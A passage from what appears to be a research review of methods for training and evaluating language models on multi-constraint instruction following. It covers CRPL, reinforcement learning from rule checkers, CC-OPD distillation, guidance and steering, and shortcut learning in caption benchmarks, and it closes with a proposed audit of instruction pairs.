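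DeepSeek wrote a separate code checker for each constraint, and Li and colleagues kept a checker only if it got at least five of six test cases right. On answers to 108 IFEval prompts, the checkers accepted no response that IFEval's own code rejected, but wrongly rejected 15 that it accepted. Wrong rejections are the better kind of error for training data, since they waste good responses but don't teach the model to write bad ones.

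The largest reported gain is on IFEval, but Li and colleagues trained on 433 of its 541 prompts and tested on the other 108, which contain the same 25 types of constraint. The other tests are therefore more informative. FollowBench includes requirements on content and style that code can't check, and here GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. Li and colleagues made the 200 prompts in Perturbed-IF with CRPL's editing method, so it tests whether a model can follow altered constraints of a kind that CRPL trains on. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint.

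| Training | IFEval test prompts | IFBench | Perturbed-IF | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 71.2 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 50.9 |
| Passing and failing answers to the same prompt | 75.7 | 24.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| CRPL, from IFEval prompts | 90.7 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| CRPL, from IFBench's training prompts | 82.2 | 34.9 | 54.0 | 57.5 |
| CRPL, from IFEval prompts and the model's own answers | 76.9 | 33.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |

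The gain is 19.5 points on IFEval but only 4.5 on FollowBench. The FollowBench gain is still meaningful, especially since the more conventional training in the second row lowered the score there. With Llama-3.1-8B, CRPL raised FollowBench from 51.5% to 55.1% and Perturbed-IF from 49.0% to 65.0%.

The comparison with the second row is confounded because the passing answers there came from DeepSeek and the failing ones from the smaller model, so training could reward DeepSeek's style. CRPL's main version drew all its responses from DeepSeek. When CRPL used the model's own answers instead, the IFEval gain fell to 5.7 points and the FollowBench gain to 2.3. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning from a stronger model. A stronger starting model also has less to gain. Qwen3-8B, which already scored 89.4% on IFEval, scored 89.1% after CRPL training on IFEval prompts, but its IFBench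 score rose from 25.6% to 29.6%.

None of these studies measures constraint sensitivity directly, but CRPL's results allow a rough estimate. A model that passes both versions of a disjoint pair must have changed its answer. If its pass rates on the original and disjoint prompts add up to more than 100%, the excess is the minimum share of pairs on which it changed its answer.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Original prompts | Disjoint versions | Both passed, at least |
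|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.2 | 51.2 | 22.4 |
| Passing and failing answers to the same prompt | 75.7 | 62.5 | 38.2 |
| CRPL | 90.7 | 68.8 | 59.5 |

These minimums assume that the edited prompts are typical of the originals, and the true shares could be much higher. Still, they suggest that CRPL taught the model to adjust its answers, not just to write in a way that suits IFEval's usual limits. Training on single prompts also raised the minimum, so the gain doesn't require pairs.

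Li and colleagues removed one relation at a time to find out which matters most. IFEval accuracy fell from 90.7% to 82.9% without disjoint pairs, 84.3% without partial overlap, and 84.7% or 85.9% without one or the other direction of containment. Disjoint pairs look most useful, as their clear contrast would suggest. But with 108 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of around three points, so the order of the other relations is uncertain.

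### Reinforcement learning from rule checkers

The main alternative to these methods is reinforcement learning without instruction pairs. The model writes several answers to a prompt, rule checkers score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues applied this to roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each. Starting from a version of Tülu 3 8B already trained with DPO, they raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. None of IFBench's 58 types of constraint appeared in training, so the gain on IFBench is strong evidence of transfer to new constraints.

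Reinforcement learning also supplies contrast between prompts. Across thousands of prompts with different tasks, a 35-word answer earns a reward when the limit is 50 words and none when the minimum is 100, so a model that ignores length constraints can't score well on both. An instruction pair makes this contrast more precise by keeping the task the same.

Results depend on how widely the training constraints vary. Pyatkin and colleagues tried training on values that never appear in the test, such as a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences when the test asks for 1 to 20. This worked less well than training on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better. When they left out whole categories of constraint, removing length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores most, while removing rules about capital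 letters or format made little difference. Evidently, models learn some skills from other constraints or already have them, but need direct training to count words and control keywords.

In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on constraints that code can check helps models meet requirements that it can't. They split 22,000 training examples into those that code could score (about 22%) and those that needed an LLM judge. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the code-checked part raised its score from 61.4% to 69.0% on FollowBench and from 44% to 49% on CFBench. Training on the much larger judged part gave 68.7% and 47%.

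They attribute this to the accuracy of the reward. Measured against human labels, the judge Qwen3-32B caught only 20.9% of the responses that broke a soft constraint when it assessed all constraints at once, and 54.7% when it assessed them one at a time. A model can therefore get a full score from such a judge without complying. To improve the mixed data, Zeng and colleagues removed prompts whose constraints the model never satisfied in a trial run and allowed at most one judged constraint per prompt. The table compares the resulting gains with CRPL's, in percentage points and from the same starting model.

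| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPL on IFEval prompts, DeepSeek's answers | +19.5 | +5.5 | +4.5 |
| CRPL on IFEval prompts, the model's own answers | +5.7 | +6.8 | +2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, code-checked constraints only | +8.3 | +2.7 | +7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, filtered mixed data | +14.8 | +11.2 | +9.5 |

On benchmarks other than IFEval, the filtered reinforcement learning produced the largest gains. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training prompts and amounts of data. Their FollowBench scores also differ by ten points before any training, so they must have graded that benchmark differently.

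Reinforcement learning can do more damage to a model's other abilities. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, Tülu's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 33.5% to 21.3%, while MuSC raised this measure for both of its models. But Zeng and colleagues report almost no change in mathematics for their 7B model (92.1% to 92.3%) and a small loss in general knowledge (74.5% to 73.1%). They contrast this with a Qwen model from Pyatkin and colleagues that scored only 15.3% in mathematics, but that model had no instruction training before reinforcement learning, so its low score doesn't show how much ability it lost.

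### Has anyone isolated the effect of the pairs?

None of these studies shows what instruction pairs add to reinforcement learning from rule checkers. Li and colleagues come closest by comparing CRPL with models from VerIF, a system that trains on rewards from both code and an LLM judge. On FollowBench, CRPL's Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1% and VerIF's Tülu 3 8B scored 53.4%. The two models differed in earlier training and data, so this comparison can't show that the pairs caused the 1.7-point gap. Pyatkin and colleagues ran DPO and reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but their DPO compared two answers to the same prompt rather than using instruction pairs.

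There is reason to expect pairs to add little when a rule checker is accurate, because the checker's scores already depend on the limit without any training. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning used in both studies, also compares only answers to the same prompt, so placing x1 and x2 next to each other in the training data doesn't change that comparison. Pairs could still help by ensuring that each task appears with several different limits.

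To measure that benefit, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same checkers, tasks, constraints and number of prompts. One copy would be trained on each task with two values of a constraint, as in the Lisbon pair. The other would be trained on the same constraints assigned to tasks at random, so that few tasks appear with both values. Researchers should then test both copies on new tasks and new types of constraint, and count how often each copy satisfies both versions of a prompt.

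## Can deleting one constraint at a time provide a word-by-word training signal?

Rule checkers and preference pairs judge a response as a whole. If an answer breaks one of eight constraints, training on that verdict makes all its words less likely, including those unrelated to the mistake. CC-OPD, the method in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (September 2026), is meant to identify which words each constraint affects. A second model scores one fixed response under the full prompt, then again with each constraint deleted in turn. If deleting "mention its trams" makes "trams" much less likely, that word depended on the constraint.

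### On-policy distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own response and the teacher scores every token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes this as a way to limit the errors that build up when a student trained only on the teacher's text has to continue its own text.

Let ht be the prompt plus the response up to token t. Training minimises, at each token,

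Σv π(v | ht) log [ π(v | ht) / PT(v | ht) ],

where π is the student, PT is the teacher and v runs over every possible next token. This quantity, the reverse KL divergence, is large when the student gives probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Computing it over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so *Muted Distillation* (2026) and CC-OPD both estimate it from the one token that the student wrote. The reward for that token, yt, is

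log PT(yt | ht) − log π(yt | ht),

which is positive when the teacher finds the token likelier than the student does. But if the prompt has eight constraints, this reward doesn't show which of them made the token likely.

### The leave-one-out reward

CC-OPD adds a second term to the reward. Let ℓ(S, t) be the teacher's log-probability of token t when the prompt contains the set of constraints S, and let C be the full set of constraints.

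1. The student writes a response to the full prompt.
2. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, computes ℓ(C, t) for every token.
3. For each constraint ci, software cuts its text out of the prompt, and the teacher scores the same response again. The difference is δi(t) = ℓ(C, t) − ℓ(C without ci, t).
4. The differences for all constraints are added up to give δ(t). A sum above 5 counts as 5, and a sum below −5 counts as −5, so that no single token dominates training.
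5. The clipped sum, multiplied by 2, joins the ordinary distillation reward.

Adding δi(t) over a whole response gives the leave-one-out score for constraint i. A positive value means that the constraint made the response likelier.

The student always trains on the full prompt, so it doesn't matter here that a compliant response stays acceptable after a constraint is deleted. The shortened prompts only help measure what each constraint contributes.

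### How constraints interact

Suppose the prompt is "Describe Lisbon in Portuguese, starting with its trams", and the student's first word is "Elétricos" (trams). Call the language constraint a and the trams constraint b. With invented numbers, the teacher might score that word as follows:

| Constraints in the prompt | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0.7% |
| a: in Portuguese | −4 | 1.8% |
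| b: starting with its trams | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| Both | −1 | 36.8% |

There are three ways to add up the effect of the constraints:

- **One deleted at a time.** Deleting a lowers the log-probability from −1 to −4.5, a difference of 3.5. Deleting b lowers it to −4, a difference of 3. The sum is 6.5.
- **All versus none.** Deleting both lowers it from −1 to −5, a difference of 4.
- **Each constraint alone.** Adding a to the bare prompt raises it by 1, and adding b raises it by 0.5. The sum is 1.5.

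The totals differ because the constraints interact. With only the Portuguese constraint, the description would more likely start with "Lisboa", and with only the trams constraint, it would more likely be in English. "Elétricos" is a natural first word only when both constraints are present. Their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Deleting either constraint removes this extra 2.5, so the leave-one-out sum counts it twice: 1.5 + 2 × 2.5 = 6.5. In general, this sum counts an interaction among k constraints k times, while the all-versus-none difference counts it once.

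CC-OPD would clip 6.5 to 5 and double it, adding 10 to the reward for this word. If the student's log-probability were −3, the ordinary reward would be only −1 − (−3) = 2.

Redundant constraints have the opposite effect. If a prompt said both "in Portuguese" and "in the language of Portugal", either phrase alone might raise the log-probability from −5 to −1. Deleting just one would then change nothing, so the leave-one-out sum would be 0 even though the all-versus-none difference is 4. The text already written can also make a constraint redundant. After "Elétricos amarelos", the teacher will probably continue in Portuguese whether or not the prompt asks for it, so most of the reward for choosing the right language falls on the first word or two.

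Interactions are common in real prompts. Across 15,450 prompts with five to ten constraints, the two sums had opposite signs on 31.9% of tokens.

### Results on two pairs of models

The training set, HIR-16K, has 16,968 prompts with an average of 7.25 constraints each. One student-teacher pair has a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. In the other, both are 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. CC-OPD uses no rule checker or judge during distillation, but both teachers had already learned from a rule checker and a judge through reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every constraint.

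| Benchmark | 1.5B student, plain distillation | 1.5B student, CC-OPD | Its 7B teacher | 4B student, plain distillation | 4B student, CC-OPD | Its 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 70.7 | 76.0 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| IFBench | 22.8 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
| MulDimIF | 69.5 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| ComplexBench | 54.4 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
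| InfoBench | 43.0 | 46.4 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| FollowBench | 38.7 | 43.8 | 51.9 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| CFBench | 34.4 | 37.8 | 51.2 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 62.7 |
| Average | 47.6 | 51.4 | 57.8 | 61.9 | 64.3 | 62.8 |

CC-OPD beat plain distillation on all seven benchmarks for both students. The researchers chose the weight of 2 and the clipping limit of 5 using IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF, which may have inflated the gains on those three. The average gain on them was 4.7 points for the smaller student and 3.8 for the larger, compared with 3.1 and 1.4 on the other four benchmarks.

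The 1.5B student trained with CC-OPD beat its much larger teacher on MulDimIF, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty. It led by 2.8 points overall and by 6.3 on the hardest level (59.4% against 53.1%). But plain distillation accounted for most of the gain, raising the student from 23.6% to 69.5% overall and to 54.9% on the hardest level. MulDimIF probably resembles the training prompts, since the student did not come as close to the teacher's score on any other benchmark. On the other six, the CC-OPD student was still 3.9 to 13.4 points behind. The 4B student beat its teacher on five benchmarks, but that teacher's average score was only 3.4 points higher than the student's before training.

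### What does the fixed-response contrast add?

CC-OPD's extra prompts could in principle help just by adding variety. To test this, the researchers put the shortened prompts into the training set and ran plain distillation on all of them. They also tried other ways of measuring the effect of the constraints. These are the results for the 1.5B student:

| Added to plain distillation | Average of seven benchmarks | MulDimIF |
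|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.6 | 69.5 |
| Shortened prompts as training data | 47.8 | 69.1 |
| Effect of each constraint alone | 48.7 | 66.4 |
| All constraints versus none | 50.5 | 71.0 |
| Random groups of constraints deleted | 50.5 | 72.1 |
| One constraint deleted at a time (CC-OPD) | 51.4 | 72.9 |

Using the shortened prompts as training data added 0.2 points, while having the teacher use them to rescore a fixed response added 3.8. In the first case, the student writes a new response to each prompt, and the teacher scores it under that prompt only. The student sees many versions of an instruction, but no response is scored under two of them. The gap between the two gains is some of the best evidence that comparing prompts for the same response can itself help training. In IOPO, however, comparing prompts for one response did no better than comparing responses to one prompt.

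Deleting the constraints one at a time matters less. A single comparison between all constraints and none gives 2.9 of the 3.8 points and needs only two teacher passes per response. The remaining 0.9 could be partly chance. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments in which repeated training runs had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points on an average of seven scores. For the 4B student, deleting random groups of constraints did about as well as deleting single ones, scoring 38.0% against 37.6% on IFBench and 76.0% against 76.2% on MulDimIF.

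Measuring each constraint's effect separately led to a lower score on MulDimIF than adding no signal, and the score fell to 45.3% on the hardest level. This fits the example above, in which the separate effects don't capture any interactions between the constraints.

### Compute costs

With an average of 7.25 constraints, the teacher has to score each response about eight times. On the smaller pair, this made each training step take 4.63 times as much computation. CC-OPD needed 15.2 times fewer steps to match plain distillation's best MulDimIF score, using about 30% of the computation (53% on the larger pair). Reaching CC-OPD's own best score took more computation. The final 1.5B student trained for half as many steps as its plain counterpart but used about 2.3 times the computation.

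Deleting only a tenth of the constraints in each prompt, usually just one, cuts the compute per step to about a third. This version reached 25.6% accuracy on IFBench, roughly halfway between plain distillation and full CC-OPD, although it trained for twice as many steps as full CC-OPD.

### Does the signal fall on the right words?

At an average token, the constraint with the largest shift accounted for 42.6% of the total size of all the shifts. The researchers compare this with the 15.0% expected if every constraint contributed equally. That baseline is easy to exceed, because the largest of several random numbers is always more than an equal share. If seven shifts had independent, exponentially distributed sizes, the largest would average 37% of the total. Any two constraints also shared about eight of their 20 most affected tokens, so some tokens seem to react to almost any deletion.

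Zhai and colleagues tested this more directly. They also deleted one constraint at a time and rescored the same response, but they then measured how much of the change in score fell on the part of the response that each rule checker reads. When a response had to end with a given phrase, about 40% of the change fell on that phrase, which made up 4% of the tokens. Across all the constraints that a response met, around 30% of the change fell on the relevant part, which made up about a tenth of the text. The change is therefore concentrated on the relevant text, but most of it still falls elsewhere. Zhai and colleagues add that a reward for length can't be assigned to particular tokens, since no single word makes a description of Lisbon too long.

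Even a shift in the right place can have the wrong sign. One CC-OPD example asks for a postscript starting with "P.S.", but the student wrote "Postscript". Deleting the constraint gave a shift of −6.65 on "Post" and +8.96 on "script". The penalty on "Post" is fair, but "script" gets a reward because a request for a postscript makes it the obvious continuation after "Post". Before clipping, the whole word therefore got a net reward of 2.3, even though it breaks the constraint. The teacher correctly gives "Postscript" a higher probability when the prompt asks for a postscript, but a higher probability doesn't mean that the word follows the instruction.

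### Guidance and steering

Other methods use the difference between two prompts when a model generates text, with no training. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, score each possible next token v as

log P(v | no prompt) + γ [ log P(v | prompt) − log P(v | no prompt) ].

With γ = 1 this is ordinary generation, and larger values exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Setting γ to 1.5 raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It also nearly doubled the computation for every answer. High values of γ worsened answers to math problems.

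The all-versus-none version of CC-OPD has almost the same form. Ignoring the clip, its reward pushes the student towards

log PT(v | all constraints) + 2 [ log PT(v | all constraints) − log PT(v | no constraints) ],

which is guidance with γ = 3, except that the task stays in the prompt and only the constraints go. CC-OPD pays for the exaggeration once, during training. This also explains how a student can overtake its teacher. Plain distillation aims for a copy of the teacher, while CC-OPD aims for a version of the teacher that responds more strongly to constraints.

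In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's internal activations for pairs of prompts with and without an instruction. They averaged the differences into a vector and added it to the activations while the model answered new prompts. When the prompt contained no format instruction, this steering raised compliance with the intended format from about 10% to 30%. A vector for brevity, applied with increasing strength, shortened one film plot from 324 words to 23. But a single vector can't carry details that vary from prompt to prompt, such as the exact sentence with which a response must end.

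### Can a teacher that misses a constraint help?

If a constraint has no effect on the teacher's predictions, deleting it changes nothing, so it adds no reward and the student learns to respond as if it weren't there. If the constraint does affect the predictions, but too weakly for the teacher to obey it, CC-OPD can help by amplifying the effect. The earlier experiments with "not" suggest that such weak effects may be common.

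The researchers also replaced the teacher with a frozen copy of the untrained student. Plain distillation can't improve the student in this setup because the two models start out identical, so any gain must come from the constraint differences. The 4B student rose from 59.4% to 61.9% on average, matching plain distillation from the trained teacher. The 1.5B student rose from 32.3% to 37.7%, far below the 51.4% it reached with a trained teacher. For this smaller model, deleting constraints one at a time was barely better than comparing all constraints with none, which gave 37.5%. With only two models, it's unclear whether size explains the difference.

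The worst case is when a constraint shifts the teacher's probabilities in the wrong direction. Stolfo and colleagues found that their vector for "do not use this word" made the banned word more likely, so they had to subtract the vector for "include this word" instead. If a teacher behaves the same way, a prompt that bans the word "trams" could make the teacher more likely to produce it, and CC-OPD would reward the student for breaking the ban.

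A prompt's wording can also change token probabilities for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) rescored fixed solutions to mathematics problems after adding to the prompt either lavish praise or harsh criticism of the solution. Of the tokens that both additions clearly affected, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction under praise as under criticism. Many were words like "So" and "Wait". Praise and criticism are cruder changes than deleting one constraint, but CC-OPD could have the same problem. *RLCSD* (2026) reduces it by comparing two prompts that both contain a hint, one correct and one incorrect, so that effects common to any hint mostly cancel. CC-OPD could replace each constraint with an irrelevant clause of the same length instead of deleting it.

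Ordinary distillation rewards have errors too. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher gave a positive signal to 40.8% of a student's incorrect mathematics answers and a negative signal to 20.4% of its correct ones. *When Teachers Mislead* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) deletes the whole prompt to find suspect signals. The method ignores a token if the teacher and student disagree strongly about it and still disagree by about the same amount without the prompt. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) checks the teacher on each prompt and uses rewards from a verifier on prompts where the teacher fails.

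A safer design uses a verifier to check whether a constraint was met, and uses deletion only to decide which words get the credit or blame. Zhai and colleagues do this, with the model in training rescoring its own responses. If the model misinterprets a constraint, the reward may go to the wrong words, but its sign can't change. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to protect the good parts of responses that score badly overall. It instructs a copy of the model to remove whatever meets a given criterion, then protects the words that the copy would no longer write.

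Zhai and colleagues' method made each training step take 10% to 20% longer. Compared with spreading each reward evenly over the response, it raised IFBench accuracy by 2.4 points for a 4B model and 3.2 for a 7B model. CC-OPD started from the same 4B model. Zhai and colleagues' version scored about the same as CC-OPD's on IFEval (85.7% against 86.1%) and IFBench (38.8% against 37.6%), but much lower on MulDimIF (65.4% against 76.2%). The comparison is rough because Zhai and colleagues trained on only the part of HIR-16K that code can check.

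CC-OPD is useful when no verifier is available, because it can use any constraint that software can delete from the prompt, as long as the teacher's token probabilities are accessible. The researchers tested it only on Qwen models, with students of up to 4 billion parameters and one training set. They didn't test multi-turn conversations or constraints given as structured fields instead of sentences.

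## Can the pairs themselves teach new shortcuts?

An instruction pair removes some shortcuts by varying only one constraint. But edited text can differ from ordinary text in ways unrelated to the constraint, and a scorer trained on the pairs could learn those differences instead.

The clearest evidence comes from image captions, where researchers use nearly the same design. A vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well an image and a caption match. Researchers test it by having it score one image with its correct caption, such as "a girl in white facing a man in black", and with an edited caption that swaps the colours. The image corresponds to a fixed response and the two captions to two prompts.

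### Picking the right caption without the image

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, examined three benchmarks whose wrong captions came from simple rules, such as swapping two words, which produced captions like "The grass is eating the horse." They gave the captions, without the images, to two text models. One rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of the two beat all 17 CLIP models. On a test of which adjective belongs to which object, the plausibility model scored 82.6% and the best CLIP model scored 63.4%.

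This weakness resembles the arbitrary offset between prompts in a reward model. The tests compare two captions for one image, so a model can pass by giving implausible captions a low score whatever the image shows.

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, with 7,512 examples. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible wrong captions, and people removed any that still fitted the image. The researchers then chose a subset in which the two text-only models each favoured the wrong caption about as often as the right one.

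They also fine-tuned CLIP on rule-made wrong captions of one kind at a time. The results show how much such training depended on the flaws in the old captions:

| Wrong captions used in training | Old test: replaced words | Old test: added negation | SugarCrepe: replaced words | SugarCrepe: added details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Replaced words | 94.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
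| Added negation | 77.2 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

Training on replaced words closed almost the whole gap to human accuracy on the old test of replaced words, but only a quarter of the gap on SugarCrepe. Training on negation gave a nearly perfect score on negated captions and changed little else. The model had probably learned that a caption containing "no" or "not" is wrong. SugarCrepe leaves out negated captions because that word alone is enough to identify them as wrong.

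SugarCrepe has shortcuts of its own. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model and tested it without images. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for a CLIP model given the images. The captioning model had been fine-tuned on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's correct captions, so it could favour captions in COCO's style. Without that fine-tuning, it still scored 79.0%. Caption length was another cue. When the wrong caption added a detail, an ordinary language model picked the right one over 90% of the time, because longer texts tend to have a lower total probability.

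Filtering against particular models removed only the cues those models used. The grammar model used in SugarCrepe's filter scored 52.7% on the finished benchmark, but two other models from the same family scored 67.8% and 68.5%.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, and matching several captions to several images. With two of each, a model that ignores the images gives the same caption the higher score both times and gets one image wrong. An instruction pair gives the same protection when both responses are compared under both prompts, but training data that keep only one prompt or one response lose it. In MuSC, for example, every rejected response comes from a shortened prompt, so a model could learn to recognise such responses.

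### Training on edits that always change the meaning

If every edit in the training data makes a caption wrong, a model can learn to detect edits without learning which ones matter. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by adding a third caption with a harmless edit. For a picture of brown grass, the captions might be "brown grass", "blue grass" and "chestnut grass", where only "blue grass" is wrong. They made 27,443 harmless replacements and 28,748 harmless swaps, such as changing "the crouched cat and the open door" to "the open door and the crouched cat".

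A model passes an item if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues call a model brittle on an item if only one correct caption scores higher. The table gives results for replacements. The third column can be calculated from the other three.

| Model | Original caption beats wrong one | Harmless edit beats wrong one | Both do | Only one does (brittle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
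| CLIP | 61.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 50.3 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| CLIP trained on harmful edits | 73.9 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| CLIP trained on harmful and harmless edits | 69.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| Random scores | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

DAC-LLM is an earlier fine-tuned version of CLIP that other researchers trained on harmful replacements and extra captions from a language model. It looks excellent when the correct caption is the original, but when both captions contain an edit, it does no better than chance and worse than the CLIP model it started from. On average, it scored harmless edits (0.131) slightly lower than harmful ones (0.134), and both below original captions (0.160).

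The third row shows that this outcome doesn't always occur. Kamath and colleagues also trained CLIP on harmful edits alone, and it became a little less brittle on replacements but more brittle on swaps (25.1% against 21.7%). DAC-LLM was trained with different captions and a different loss as well as different edits, so the edits may not be the only cause.

A large gap between the first and third result columns isn't proof of edit detection either. Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, trained CLIP without any wrong captions made by editing. Their model ranked the original above the wrong caption in 68.3% of replacement items, but ranked both correct captions above the wrong one in only 48.5%. So some of the difficulty with synonyms arises even without training on edits.

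Kamath and colleagues also report that the habit spread from one type of edit to another, but their numbers support this only weakly. The five models trained on replacements were brittle on 23.2% of swaps on average, compared with 21.7% for CLIP, and two of them were less brittle than CLIP. Models trained on swaps were less brittle than CLIP on replacements, at 20.7% compared with 23.2%.

To fix this, they trained on one harmful and one harmless edit of each caption. Compared with training on harmful edits alone, this reduced brittleness on both replacements and swaps, but accuracy on original captions fell by 4.9 points for replacements. A model trained on harmless edits alone ranked the original above the wrong caption in only 58.5% of replacement items, below CLIP, presumably because it had learned to ignore edits.

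The type of harmless edit also mattered. A model trained on harmful and harmless replacements was still brittle on 26.5% of swaps, while one trained on harmful and harmless swaps was brittle on 21.2%. Loose paraphrases were a poor substitute for these edits. When other researchers added them to the training of the SVLC model, the share of replacement items on which it ranked both correct captions highest rose only from 44.5% to 45.0%, and accuracy on original captions fell from 76.6% to 64.3%. This suggests that paraphrases for instruction pairs should be about as small as the constraint edits and change the same part of the prompt.

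Later work confirms that the usual test can hide the problem. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption, in different words, to SugarCrepe's items. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) reports that, on items with replaced words, DAC-LLM scored 89.4% to CLIP's 80.0% on SugarCrepe, but only 53.7% to CLIP's 69.5% on SugarCrepe++. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of nine models designed to handle such edits scored below CLIP on the same part of SugarCrepe++.

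Both groups found ways to avoid the loss. Peleg and colleagues trained on four correct captions for every wrong one, and one version of their model reached 75.6% on the same SugarCrepe++ items. Pham and colleagues matched images to short phrases such as "a red couch" instead of using edited captions. Their model reached 79.7%, while the same starting model reached 73.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

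### Four shortcuts for an instruction scorer

A reward model or judge trained on instruction pairs could also learn shortcuts, such as recognising which prompt was edited. If people wrote the original prompts and a language model inserted the new constraints, sometimes awkwardly, the scorer could give every response a lower mark under the awkward prompt. To test for this, researchers can replace the response with a fixed, uninformative reply and check whether it still scores higher under the original prompts.

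Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a control of this kind on existing reward models. Each model scored a fixed reply under an original prompt and three related tasks. Five models scored the reply highest under the original prompt about 25% of the time, which is the chance rate with four prompts. Two others did so 43% and 47% of the time. With the real response, the rates were 94% to 97%. So some reward models prefer the original prompt for reasons unrelated to the response. It is still only a prediction that training on instruction pairs would strengthen this preference.

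A scorer might also react to any change in the prompt, so that a paraphrase alters its preferences about as much as a new constraint does. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small, meaning-preserving changes can push an existing reward model's accuracy below chance. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) comes closer to an instruction pair, because it keeps a robot's recorded movements fixed and paraphrases the instruction. When the paraphrase shifted between describing the action and describing its goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched between "failure" and "success" on more than half of the recordings. Models trained to score robots were much steadier.

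Those scorers had not been trained on instruction pairs, so the results show that the fault exists but not that pairs cause it. WISE found the same fault in answering models by rewording word counts. Training can reduce it. In *reWordBench*, teaching a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved its loss of accuracy on hard chat questions.

The third shortcut is matching words. Suppose the prompts are "Describe Lisbon and mention its trams" and "Describe Lisbon and mention its castle". If one response contains "trams" and the other "castle", a program that counts shared words gets all four cells right. A test can expose this shortcut by asking for a description that does *not* mention trams and by using a response that calls them "streetcars", because the program would get both wrong.

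The evidence for this shortcut with instructions is indirect. For example, a steering vector from Stolfo and colleagues made a banned word more likely. The idea that pairs teach scorers to match words is a prediction, but the way people build the pairs could encourage such matching. For the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), a language model reads four responses and writes a tailored prompt for each, so a prompt could reuse words from its response. The benchmark also includes two paraphrases of every prompt, which would remove some of those matches.

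Finally, a scorer might learn only the constraint types in its training pairs, as Joshi and He's model of incomplete edits would predict. This would show up as higher sensitivity to word limits, for example, but no improvement on banned words. Answering models trained with CRPL showed a similar pattern, improving most on the constraint types in the training data. For scorers, the closest evidence is the CLIP model that learned about negated captions and little else.

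### Auditing a small set of pairs

The following audit combines the controls from these studies. It uses 120 instruction pairs, 20 for each of six constraint types. Every pair has two responses, all four cells, and a paraphrase of each prompt.

1. **Hide the prompt.** A scorer that sees only the responses ranks them the same way for both prompts, so it gets exactly half of the comparisons right. A higher score means that some cells are missing or mislabelled. Next, train a small classifier to guess which response belongs to the edited prompt. If it succeeds, training on one row of the table would be risky.

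2. **Hide the response.** Put the same neutral reply in every cell and count how often the scorer prefers the original prompt. With 120 pairs, anything between about 41% and 59% is consistent with chance.

3. **Show only the edited phrase and the response.** A scorer needs nothing more than "in under 50 words" to judge a word limit, so passing here is not a fault. If it passes here but fails with the full prompt, it overlooked the constraint among the other text. Also run a program that counts shared words. If the program does almost as well as the scorer, the pairs can't rule out word matching.

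4. **Add the paraphrases.** The preferred response should stay the same when a paraphrase replaces either prompt.

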